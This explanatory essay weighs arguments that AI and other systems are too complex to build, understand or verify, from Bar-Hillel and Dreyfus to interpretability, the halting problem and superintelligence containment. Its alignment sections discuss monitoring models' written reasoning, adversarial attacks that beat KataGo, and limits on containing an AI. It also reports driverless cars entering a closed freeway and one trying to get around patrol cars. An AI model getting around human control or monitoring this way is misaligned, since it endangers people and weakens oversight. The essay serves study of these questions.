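# Arguments that systems are too complex to understand: which failed, which held, and why

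## What a complexity argument claims

A complexity argument claims that something is too complex to be built, understood or verified. For about seventy years, philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have made such arguments about systems such as translation programs, ordinary software, the weather and, most recently, the neural networks behind chatbots. Some are mathematical proofs, while others are closer to forecasts of what engineers will manage or analogies with sciences that have struggled.

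In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that such translation was not feasible because it requires general knowledge of the world, and people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that a neural network that takes up terabytes probably has no explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

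The subjects differ, but the reasoning has the same form:

1. The system has feature C.
2. Nothing with feature C can be understood (or built, or verified).
3. So this system cannot be.

For Bar-Hillel, C is dependence on an unlimited stock of knowledge. For Hendrycks and Hiscott, it is being vastly larger than anything a person can hold in mind. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first is often easy to check, for example by looking up the size of a file. The argument depends mostly on the second, which is a claim about everything that has C, so one counterexample would refute it. A defender can change "nothing" to "hardly anything", but then the conclusion weakens to "probably not". Hendrycks and Hiscott hedge in this way from the start.

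Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, says it is "literally not possible" to construct a tractable theory of a large neural network. He argues that any theory of such a network would be an unstructured catalogue of billions of numbers, and that the only way to use it would be to run the network. Nobody could then prove anything general about the network, and engineers could learn nothing from a passed test except that the network had passed it.

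A network's file shows that it contains billions of numbers, but researchers disagree about whether those numbers are "unstructured" or have a structure that people could describe more briefly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the premise that there is structure. They argue that a network that copes with examples absent from its training has picked up regularities in the world, and that these regularities make a short description possible. They conjecture that humans can understand everything important in the behaviour of such a system, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They offer no argument that the principle is true, only that their field depends on at least a weak version of it. The opposite generalisation, that the numbers are unstructured, is also unproven.

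### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 1 and 0.5, its weights are 2 and −3, and its constant is 0.1. The sum is 2 − 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A common rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so this neuron passes 0.6 to the next layer. Nearly all of the network's arithmetic consists of steps like these. The weights and constants are called the network's parameters (people often say "weights" for both), and they determine what the network computes.

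A training program sets these numbers automatically. It starts from some initial values, measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones on a set of examples, adjusts the weights to shrink the error, and repeats (Stein and Raidl, 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*). Researchers then test the result on examples they held back. None of these steps requires anyone to know how the finished network does its job.

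Researchers can read every number in a neural network, compute its output for any input, repeat an experiment exactly and alter any part at will. Biologists have nothing like this access to a cell. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, knowing each part perfectly has not given researchers an understanding of the whole.

Interpretability research tries to close the gap by explaining a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers often break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. A part of the network said to be responsible for a particular behaviour is called a circuit.

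### Cannot be built, understood or verified

These are three different conclusions, and people often confuse them. Bar-Hillel's conclusion was about whether a translation machine could be built. He assumed that someone would have to supply the machine with human knowledge, so it seemed impossible to build because that knowledge was impossible to write down. But developers have trained networks that write, translate and program, without first understanding how anyone, or anything, does these things. A system that is too complex to understand may therefore still be possible to build.

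Verification means proving that a system satisfies a precisely stated property, called the specification, on every input in a stated range. For a network that recognises road signs, a specification might be that the answer stays "stop sign" for every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one step of brightness in each pixel. Testing checks some of those images, while a proof covers all of them. Writing the specification can be the hardest part, because a property like "the system does no harm" is difficult to state exactly, unlike "the label does not change".

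Worden uses an example to argue that nobody could verify a system without understanding it first. A program multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, and it passes 120 tests. Worden says we still should not trust it, because any untested entry might be wrong and we have no simple theory of the table from which to prove that it works.

Worden is right about the 120 tests. But if the table covers whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, it has 100 million entries, and an ordinary computer can check them all against standard multiplication in seconds. This check can fully guarantee that the table is correct without showing where it came from. A chatbot has too many possible inputs to check this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are roughly 10<sup>470</sup> possible hundred-word messages. But a proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one, as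 in school algebra, so Worden's conclusion also needs the premise that no such proof exists for networks.

Published impossibility claims about AI do separate some of these conclusions. The list *Impossibility theorems in AI* has separate entries for unverifiability, unpredictability and unexplainability, and defines the last as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. That definition allows explanations that are mostly accurate. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed this literature in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some of the theorems rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. They concluded that the results that work by logical deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a real limit, though engineers in most fields work without such guarantees.

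### Four kinds of understanding

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict what it will do, explain why it does it, change it in a chosen way, or guarantee something about it.

Whether people understand the weather depends on whether understanding means being able to explain it, predict it, change it or guarantee something about it. They can explain a thunderstorm as warm, moist air that rises, cools and drops its water. Forecasters predict tomorrow's rain well, but can hardly predict the rain on a given day next month. People can barely change the weather, and nobody can steer a thunderstorm away from a town. Forecasters can also guarantee very little about the weather, and no sensible one would guarantee a dry Saturday three weeks from now.

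Meteorologists work with pressure, temperature and humidity rather than following individual molecules, as Hendrycks and Hiscott note. Describing a system by fewer, larger-scale quantities is called coarse-graining. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that we similarly explain human behaviour, routinely, by beliefs, desires and intentions while knowing very little about the neurons involved. For neural networks, by contrast, the paper finds a large gap between the low-level mechanisms and descriptions of behaviour, with no agreement yet on what should count as an explanation.

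With networks too, people can have some of the four abilities without the others. Developers can change a chatbot's behaviour by training it further, often without being able to explain what the extra training changed inside it. They can find out how it will respond to a particular message by running it, but that is prediction only in a weak sense. Sharkey and colleagues require more of understanding, which they define as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it more precisely.

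How good an explanation has to be depends on what it is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a network, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system may require a much more exact one. An argument that a system is too complex to explain exactly can therefore be right even if a rough explanation is possible.

### Four meanings of "complex"

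The feature C also varies. "Complexity" can refer to at least four things, and a system can have one without the others.

A large number of parts is an obstacle to understanding a system only when we have no short description that covers most of them. Large neural networks have billions of parameters. A grain of table salt has far more parts, about a billion billion atoms, but a short description of its repeating pattern covers nearly all of them.

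Some arguments that a system is too complex to understand are based on its number of possible states. A large number is an obstacle when people have to go through the states one at a time, but sometimes a simple rule covers them all. Twenty light switches can be set in about a million ways, and three hundred in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the switches control a lamp that comes on whenever at least one of them is up, anyone can still say what every setting does.

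Some questions are **hard to compute**, meaning they have an answer but finding it takes a great deal of computation. Suppose a school wants to fit its exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two at once. The school can check a finished timetable quickly, but finding one can be very slow, and no known method is fast on every possible set of exams. The problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most specialists believe that no method is fast in all cases, but nobody has proved it.

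Computer scientists show that one problem is at least as hard as another by reduction, which means translating the second problem into the first. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can be translated into exam timetabling. Each country becomes an exam, and each shared border becomes a pupil who sits both exams. A timetable with three slots in which no pupil has two exams at once then gives a colouring of the map. Any fast method for timetables would therefore also be a fast method for maps, so timetabling is at least as hard as map colouring.

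All this concerns the worst case, the hardest inputs that a problem allows. The typical case, the inputs that arise in practice, may be much easier. For example, schools publish exam timetables every year, even though exam timetabling is hard in the worst case.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm, even with unlimited computing time, answers it correctly for every case. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Here too, the limit applies to a single method for all cases, and some individual cases are easy to answer, such as a program that prints one word and ends.

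**Sensitive to small changes.** In Stein and Raidl's example, a ball is placed on the ridge of a roof, and a tiny difference in its position decides which side it rolls down. This system has one moving part. Such sensitivity is a defining property of chaotic systems. Many complex systems have it too, but Stein and Raidl distinguish complexity from chaos.

Worden's argument combines several of these meanings. Worden claims that the network has billions of weights (many parts), that the only way to learn what it does is to run it (computational irreducibility, if there really is no shortcut), and that an arbitrarily small change of input might completely change the output (sensitivity). Each of these factual claims needs its own evidence, and the size of the network does not establish the other two. Running a network on one input is fairly quick, but questions about all inputs together are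 hard.

### Why it matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in ways that reflect human intentions and values. Interpretability is one of the main strategies. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that people who understand how a model makes its decisions can better judge whether it is behaving safely. If nobody can understand or check networks, plans that rely on doing so waste money and talent, and may give developers unjustified confidence. The essay *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that an advanced AI's interactions with its surroundings will plausibly be computationally irreducible, so studying its fine-grained internals is unlikely to yield a reliable safety plan.

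The opposite mistake, accepting a bad argument that inspecting a model's internals is hopeless, could also do real damage. Developers now often watch for trouble by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a growing concern at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that this will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. If that happens, inspecting the internals will become more valuable.

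Researchers have not settled the question. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported that Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped establish the view that networks are tangled, now considers most neurons readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. His team had already moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to understand networks fully to uses such as monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour. Both teams still study the insides of networks, but they aim for less understanding in the near term than they once did.

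People who accept a complexity argument disagree about what to do next. Worden wants to enclose the network in a guardrail simple enough to prove safe, so that safety no longer depends on what the network does. Hendrycks and Hiscott would study patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study pressure systems. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) defends a conclusion about as strong as its title, but still grants that partial, local explanations have significant value for safety.

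## Too many possibilities to search

No computer could go through all the possibilities involved in choosing between meanings in a translation, choosing a chess move or predicting the shape of a protein. From about 1960, several well-known critics of artificial intelligence cited such numbers to argue that computers would not do these things well. This reasoning is easiest to judge using the example of a combination lock.

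A lock with twenty dials of ten digits each has 10<sup>20</sup> settings. A thief who tries a billion settings a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 200 tries. Both locks have the same number of settings, but the clicking lock has structure, a regularity that makes it possible to rule out many possibilities without checking them.

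The number of possibilities therefore limits exhaustive search, which tries every one. To rule out all other methods, a sceptic also has to show that the problem has no structure a method could use. A sceptic can show this for a silent lock, where each failed try eliminates one setting and reveals nothing else, but nobody has shown it for translation, chess or proteins.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel based his case against automatic translation on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, pens and playpens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make this choice.

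Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, suggested that a program could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring knowledge that is not on the page. A program that merely associates "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the writing-tool meaning in "The pen was in the inkstand", but will also choose it, wrongly, in "The inkstand was in the pen".

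When colleagues proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge, Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia. He said that people know infinitely many facts, and gave the example of a room with eight chairs. Someone who knows there are eight also knows there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. But he also pointed out that people infer these facts from the first one rather than storing them all, and he granted that a machine might do the same. This left him with the much weaker claim that nobody in 1960 had a serious proposal for how a machine would do it.

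Bar-Hillel estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence had a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings, and that a program might cut these to about eighty (four words with three renderings each, or 3<sup>4</sup> = 81). He warned that the remaining work would take many times the effort of getting that far, though many people thought most of the work was then done. If he was right, the number of possibilities is a poor measure of how much work remains, and a large number at the start does not show that a problem is hopeless.

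Bar-Hillel expected no fully automatic, high-quality translation in the foreseeable future. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, reporting that he and a growing minority were now quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the work of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. However, a heading in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which his "pen" argument was an appendix, describes partly mechanised translation as attainable in the near future.

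He was right about the near future. US government agencies spent about $20 million on the research, but in 1966 a National Academy of Sciences committee saw no predictable prospect of useful machine translation, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recounted in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

The prediction that computers would never manage this was wrong. From around 1990, researchers wrote programs that estimated translations from large collections of text that people had already translated, and in the 2010s they turned to neural networks. Today's chatbots can translate Little John's story and correctly take "pen" to mean a playpen. They acquired the necessary knowledge by training on text, so nobody had to compile it in an encyclopedia for them.

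### Chess and the growing tree

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a RAND Corporation paper, compared such predictions with the results. The chess program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

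Dreyfus thought the trouble was exponential growth. A chess position allows about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead means 30 × 30 = 900 sequences, and looking six ahead means 729 million. A program therefore has to ignore most moves. Dreyfus argued that every known rule for doing this either threw away some good moves or left too many to examine.

Dreyfus observed that human chess players first notice that a rook is undefended, or that one side of the board looks weak, without checking each piece in turn. They then work through particular moves, which he called "counting out". He believed that digital computers could count out but could not notice things this way, because they handle only separate, explicit items of information. He classed chess and Go as "uncomputable games", and he listed no kind of program that could translate natural language.

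He argued that outside games, even the list of things to consider has no end. A horse may lose a race because it is allergic to goldenrod, or because its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a scathing reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that people also overlook things, so everyone would fail the racing test. He also objected that Dreyfus considered only the most obvious method for each problem and treated its failure as proof that the problem had no solution. Articles on chess programs often began by noting that nobody could search the whole game, but Papert wrote that no serious mathematician would take this to mean that no practical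 method for perfect play could exist.

A chess program can ignore many moves without risk. Suppose it has found that move A leads to at least a draw. It then considers move B and finds a reply that wins for the opponent. It can drop B without looking at the other 29 replies, because none of them could make B better than A. Programmers were already using this technique, called alpha-beta pruning, in the 1960s. At best, a program looking six moves ahead has to evaluate about 54,000 final positions instead of 729 million, and its choice is just as good. The number of positions still grows exponentially with each move ahead, so Dreyfus was right that a program could not search to the end of the game in this way.

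Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a new MIT program, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and he replied that this had been a statement of fact, not a prediction. That was a fair defense of that sentence, but his theory did make predictions. In his 1972 book, he said that MacHack seemed to have reached "a point of saturation" and that further significant progress in artificial intelligence was "extremely unlikely".

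IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had forecast. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second, and much of its knowledge of which positions were good came from human experts. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues went further with checkers and proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, but the proof took only about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations, because they could show that most positions did not affect the result.

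### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, whether AI deserved its funding. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from other scientists. Lighthill spent two months on the survey, and John McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that he listed many authors but referred to no specific papers.

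Lighthill singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of the field's disappointments. As a program's store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows far faster. Ten facts can form about a thousand groups, and a hundred can form about 10<sup>30</sup>.

Lighthill found that programs avoided the combinatorial explosion only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject. The best chess programs played like a good English county club player, and he mainly credited the human experience behind their formula for judging positions. Programs could learn to recognise spoken words only from tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. He admired Terry Winograd's program, which could hold a conversation about blocks on a table, but expected the explosion to prevent anyone from extending its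 methods to a much wider range of subjects.

Lighthill reported a general view that nobody would build a system with broad knowledge and a general ability to learn in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate beyond 2000. He was right about this. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. His judgments about particular tasks were less accurate. He thought that machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by 1998 a system built around a neural network was reading several million bank cheques a day. He also wrote that nobody then considered learning programs applicable to computer chess. In 2017 the company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

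British academics and the research council lost confidence in AI because of the survey, long before anyone could check its forecasts. Their confidence did not recover for almost a decade.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 361 points. Each point can be empty, black or white, which gives 3<sup>361</sup> arrangements, or about 10<sup>172</sup>. In 2016 John Tromp calculated the exact number of legal arrangements, which is about 2.1 × 10<sup>170</sup>. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

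Tromp calculated the number of legal Go positions, which makes the game look hopeless to search, without listing them all. His program worked across the board point by point and grouped partly filled boards that had the same kind of boundary, because only the boundary affects which continuations are legal.

Go has more possible games than positions. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10<sup>360</sup> games. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues at DeepMind explained how their program AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to play while examining only a tiny fraction of these games.

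The policy network gave each legal move a probability, so the search could concentrate on a few promising moves instead of all 250. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the expert's next move 57% of the time. The value network, trained on games the program had played against itself, estimated who was likely to win from a given position, so the search did not have to continue to the end of every game. Following five moves at each turn for ten turns produces about 10 million sequences, which a computer can handle.

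AlphaGo did not use fixed limits like these. It explored the game in thousands of short trips from the current position, and at each step of a trip it took the move with the highest score:

score = average result so far + c × (policy network's probability) ÷ (1 + number of earlier visits)

Here c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. If c is 1, a move that the policy network gives a probability of 0.4 starts with a bonus of 0.4. After three visits the bonus has fallen to 0.1, and the program keeps choosing the move only if the results are good. A move with a probability of 0.001 gets almost no bonus, so the program rarely visits it. At the end of each trip, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game and updated the averages. After all its trips, it played the move it had visited most.

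AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Against Fan Hui it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In his 1965 table, Dreyfus had listed "global intuition and detailed counting out" as the appropriate procedure for chess and Go. This is a fair description of AlphaGo, which runs on digital computers. Dreyfus thought such computers could never supply the intuition.

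The huge number of possibilities still matters to anyone who wants a guarantee, because a program that learns which ones to ignore may ignore one that matters. AlphaGo played very well, but nobody could prove that its moves were the best. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a later program that plays better than any human. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into unusual positions that it misjudged.

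### How proteins fold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it usually has to fold into a particular shape to work. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal considered a chain of 150 amino acids, whose shape depends on about 450 angles. He estimated that the chain would have 10<sup>300</sup> possible shapes even if we measured the angles only to about six degrees. Proteins fold within seconds, which leaves time to try perhaps 10<sup>8</sup> shapes.

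Since proteins fold all the time, Levinthal concluded that they do not search for their shape at random. He proposed that nearby parts of the chain quickly settle together and guide the rest. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi showed with a simple model that a small energy penalty for each wrong local arrangement is enough to reduce the folding time to a realistic length. The penalties allow the chain to get one part right before the others are.

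During the 1990s several groups, including Ron Unger and John Moult in 1993, proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models of a protein, which seemed to be a further obstacle to predicting the shapes by computer. But an NP-hardness proof concerns the worst case, and living things use only a small selection of the possible chains, mostly ones that fold reliably.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes very accurately in CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results. Half of its predictions placed the chain's backbone to within about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

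AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without trying out possible shapes one after another. It compares the protein with related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact in the folded protein. Its neural network learned how to turn such clues into a shape from the many thousands of structures that laboratories had already determined.

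AlphaFold is much less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, which shows how much it depends on clues from related proteins. It usually predicts one shape, although some proteins switch between several and others have stretches with no fixed shape. It was not designed to predict how a single mutation changes a structure. It also predicts only the finished shape, not how the chain folds into it, so Levinthal's question about how proteins fold is partly separate from the problem AlphaFold solved.

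### Perceptrons: a true theorem and a wrong guess

In 1969 Papert made a mistake similar to the one he had found in Dreyfus. In *Perceptrons*, he and Marvin Minsky studied neural networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, and proved that such networks cannot do certain simple things. The best-known example is making a neuron switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The neuron has weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> and a constant b, and it switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs plus b is above zero.

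| Inputs | Neuron should be | So the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | off | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 and 0 | on | w<sub>1</sub> + b > 0 |
| 0 and 1 | on | w<sub>2</sub> + b > 0 |
| 1 and 1 | off | w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights will work, however long anyone trains the neuron. Minsky and Papert proved more general results. For example, such a network can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots only if at least one of the detectors that feed it receives input from the whole picture.

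For two inputs, a second layer removes the difficulty. One neuron adds the inputs, and another adds them, subtracts 1 and turns any negative result into zero. The output is the first neuron's result minus twice the second's. It is 0 with no inputs on, 1 − 0 = 1 with one on, and 2 − 2 = 0 with both on.

Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could represent more, but they doubted that studying them would lead anywhere. They called for research to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams gave influential demonstrations of backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's error to find how to adjust the weights in every layer. AlphaGo, AlphaFold and today's chatbots all use networks with many layers, trained this way.

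Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, separates the proven claim about what a single layer can represent from a broader reading, that even networks with many layers could not handle complex functions at a practical size. He finds that a surprising number of arguments against language models concern whether a network can learn something from a feasible amount of data. Such arguments are hard to settle in advance. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller saw the language model GPT-2 fail to complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, released the same year, could do simple sums.

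### What the sceptics got right

The sceptics described the programs of their day accurately, often more accurately than the people who built them. Simon's predictions had not come true by his deadlines, and by 1967 Newell had given up on the General Problem Solver, which was supposed to reason about problems of any kind. The sceptics' advice was often sensible too. Bar-Hillel wanted people to correct machine translations, and Dreyfus wanted people and computers to share the work, when machines could not yet be relied on alone. The methods that eventually succeeded needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1970.

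Papert had raised this last point in 1968, when he complained that Dreyfus judged all digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade. Even if those machines failed at a task, it was still worth asking what a machine with a million times their capacity could do. The sceptics wrongly concluded from the limits of existing programs that no program could ever do better.

People have also argued from Gödel's theorems that machines cannot match human thought, and Landgrebe and Smith argue the same from the mathematics of complex systems. Building a machine disproves the claim that nobody can build it, whatever premises the claim rests on.

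Machines now do much of what the early sceptics thought was out of reach. Simon's forecast of an important new theorem has come true, though decades late. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). AI agents also do much practical research, but not yet reliably. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

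Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that nobody expected an artificially intelligent robot to be able to cross a busy street. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. That month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

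## No general checker

Better programs proved the early sceptics wrong, but other complexity arguments start from theorems about what any program can do, which no future computer will overturn. According to one of these theorems, no program can correctly check every other program. Several authors have concluded from this that nobody can check an advanced AI system either.

### The halting problem

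A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will finish, but one that counts up from one and stops only at zero will run forever. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program does not always give the answer, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues compare the proof to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and does the opposite of what its entry predicts, so the entry is wrong either way.

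The same trick works with a program. Suppose someone has written a checker that is always right about whether a program will stop. A programmer then writes a program called Contrary, which runs the checker on a copy of its own code. If the answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

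Only the checker that Contrary contains is certain to be wrong about it. A different checker may well give the right answer for Contrary, but it will be wrong about some other program.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide such a property correctly for every program. The theorem does not cover whether a program is longer than a hundred lines, because that depends on the program's text.

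The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose a company sells a perfect safety checker, and "unsafe" means that a program will at some point delete the user's files. Take any program P and any input w. P runs in a sealed-off part of the computer, so it cannot delete anything itself. Now write a new program, Q, with two steps:

1. Run P on w and ignore the result.
2. Delete the user's files.

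Suppose a program Q runs another program P on input w, then deletes the files. If P runs forever, Q never deletes anything and does no harm. So Q is unsafe exactly when P stops on w, and we could use the checker's result for Q to determine whether P stops. A perfect safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

The same reasoning works for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as insulting the user. Under some definitions of "safe", such as always answering, a program that runs forever in silence is unsafe. The second step should then be something safe, and we can again use the checker's verdict to determine whether P stops.

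### Gödel and the human mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used a related theorem to argue that the human mind is not a machine. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of rules for proving statements of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. (A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.) He showed how to build a formula that amounts to "This formula cannot be proved in the system". A system that proved this formula would contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove it, and the formula is true.

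In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that a machine follows definite rules, so it corresponds to a formal system and cannot produce that system's Gödel formula as a truth, while a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the formula is true. If engineers add the formula to the machine, they get a new machine with its own Gödel formula. Turing had already objected that people make mistakes too, and that nobody can beat all machines at once. Lucas answered that a single difference, however trivial, shows that the mind is not that machine.

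The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. According to Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, he supposes that some formal system captures his reasoning, and adds that he knows his reasoning is sound.

The usual reply, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, is that people do not know this. Gödel's formula is certain to be true only if the system is consistent, and his second theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. If people are machines, they may be unable to establish that they are consistent, and therefore that their own formula is true. Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of consistency. He argued that people drop contradictions when they notice them, but this leaves the ones they have not noticed.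 *The Anti-Mechanist Argument Based on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Quinon, 2020) discusses Krajewski's further objection that nobody can state the assumption of human consistency formally, as the argument requires.

Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that the rules behind a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to write down the formula for them. C. H. Whiteley had offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula," which everyone else can see is true but which limits Lucas in the way Gödel's formula limits a machine.

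Even if Lucas was right, his argument sets hardly any limit on what AI can do, because he granted that machines might reproduce any particular piece of mental behaviour and outdo people at most of these behaviours.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) draws a conclusion about what people can verify, rather than what they can build, as Lucas did. A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. Containing one, in the paper's sense, means blocking its program whenever running it would harm humans and allowing it otherwise, which requires a test for harm. The paper's proof that no such test exists is the proof of Rice's theorem, with "harm humans" as the second step.

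This result is about all programs, while a superintelligence would be just one. To connect the two, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Predicting what it will do would then include predicting every program it might run. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work within such restrictions.

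*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers also want to know about particular programs, and they could design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary ones.

The ability to run any program is not enough to support the argument. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and people can still check the one it is running.

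*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* goes further than Alfonseca and colleagues.

This 2024 paper concludes from the halting problem that computers are "inherently incapable" of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before running them. That is false as stated, because a simple checker can determine that a countdown from ten will stop.

### From every program to one program

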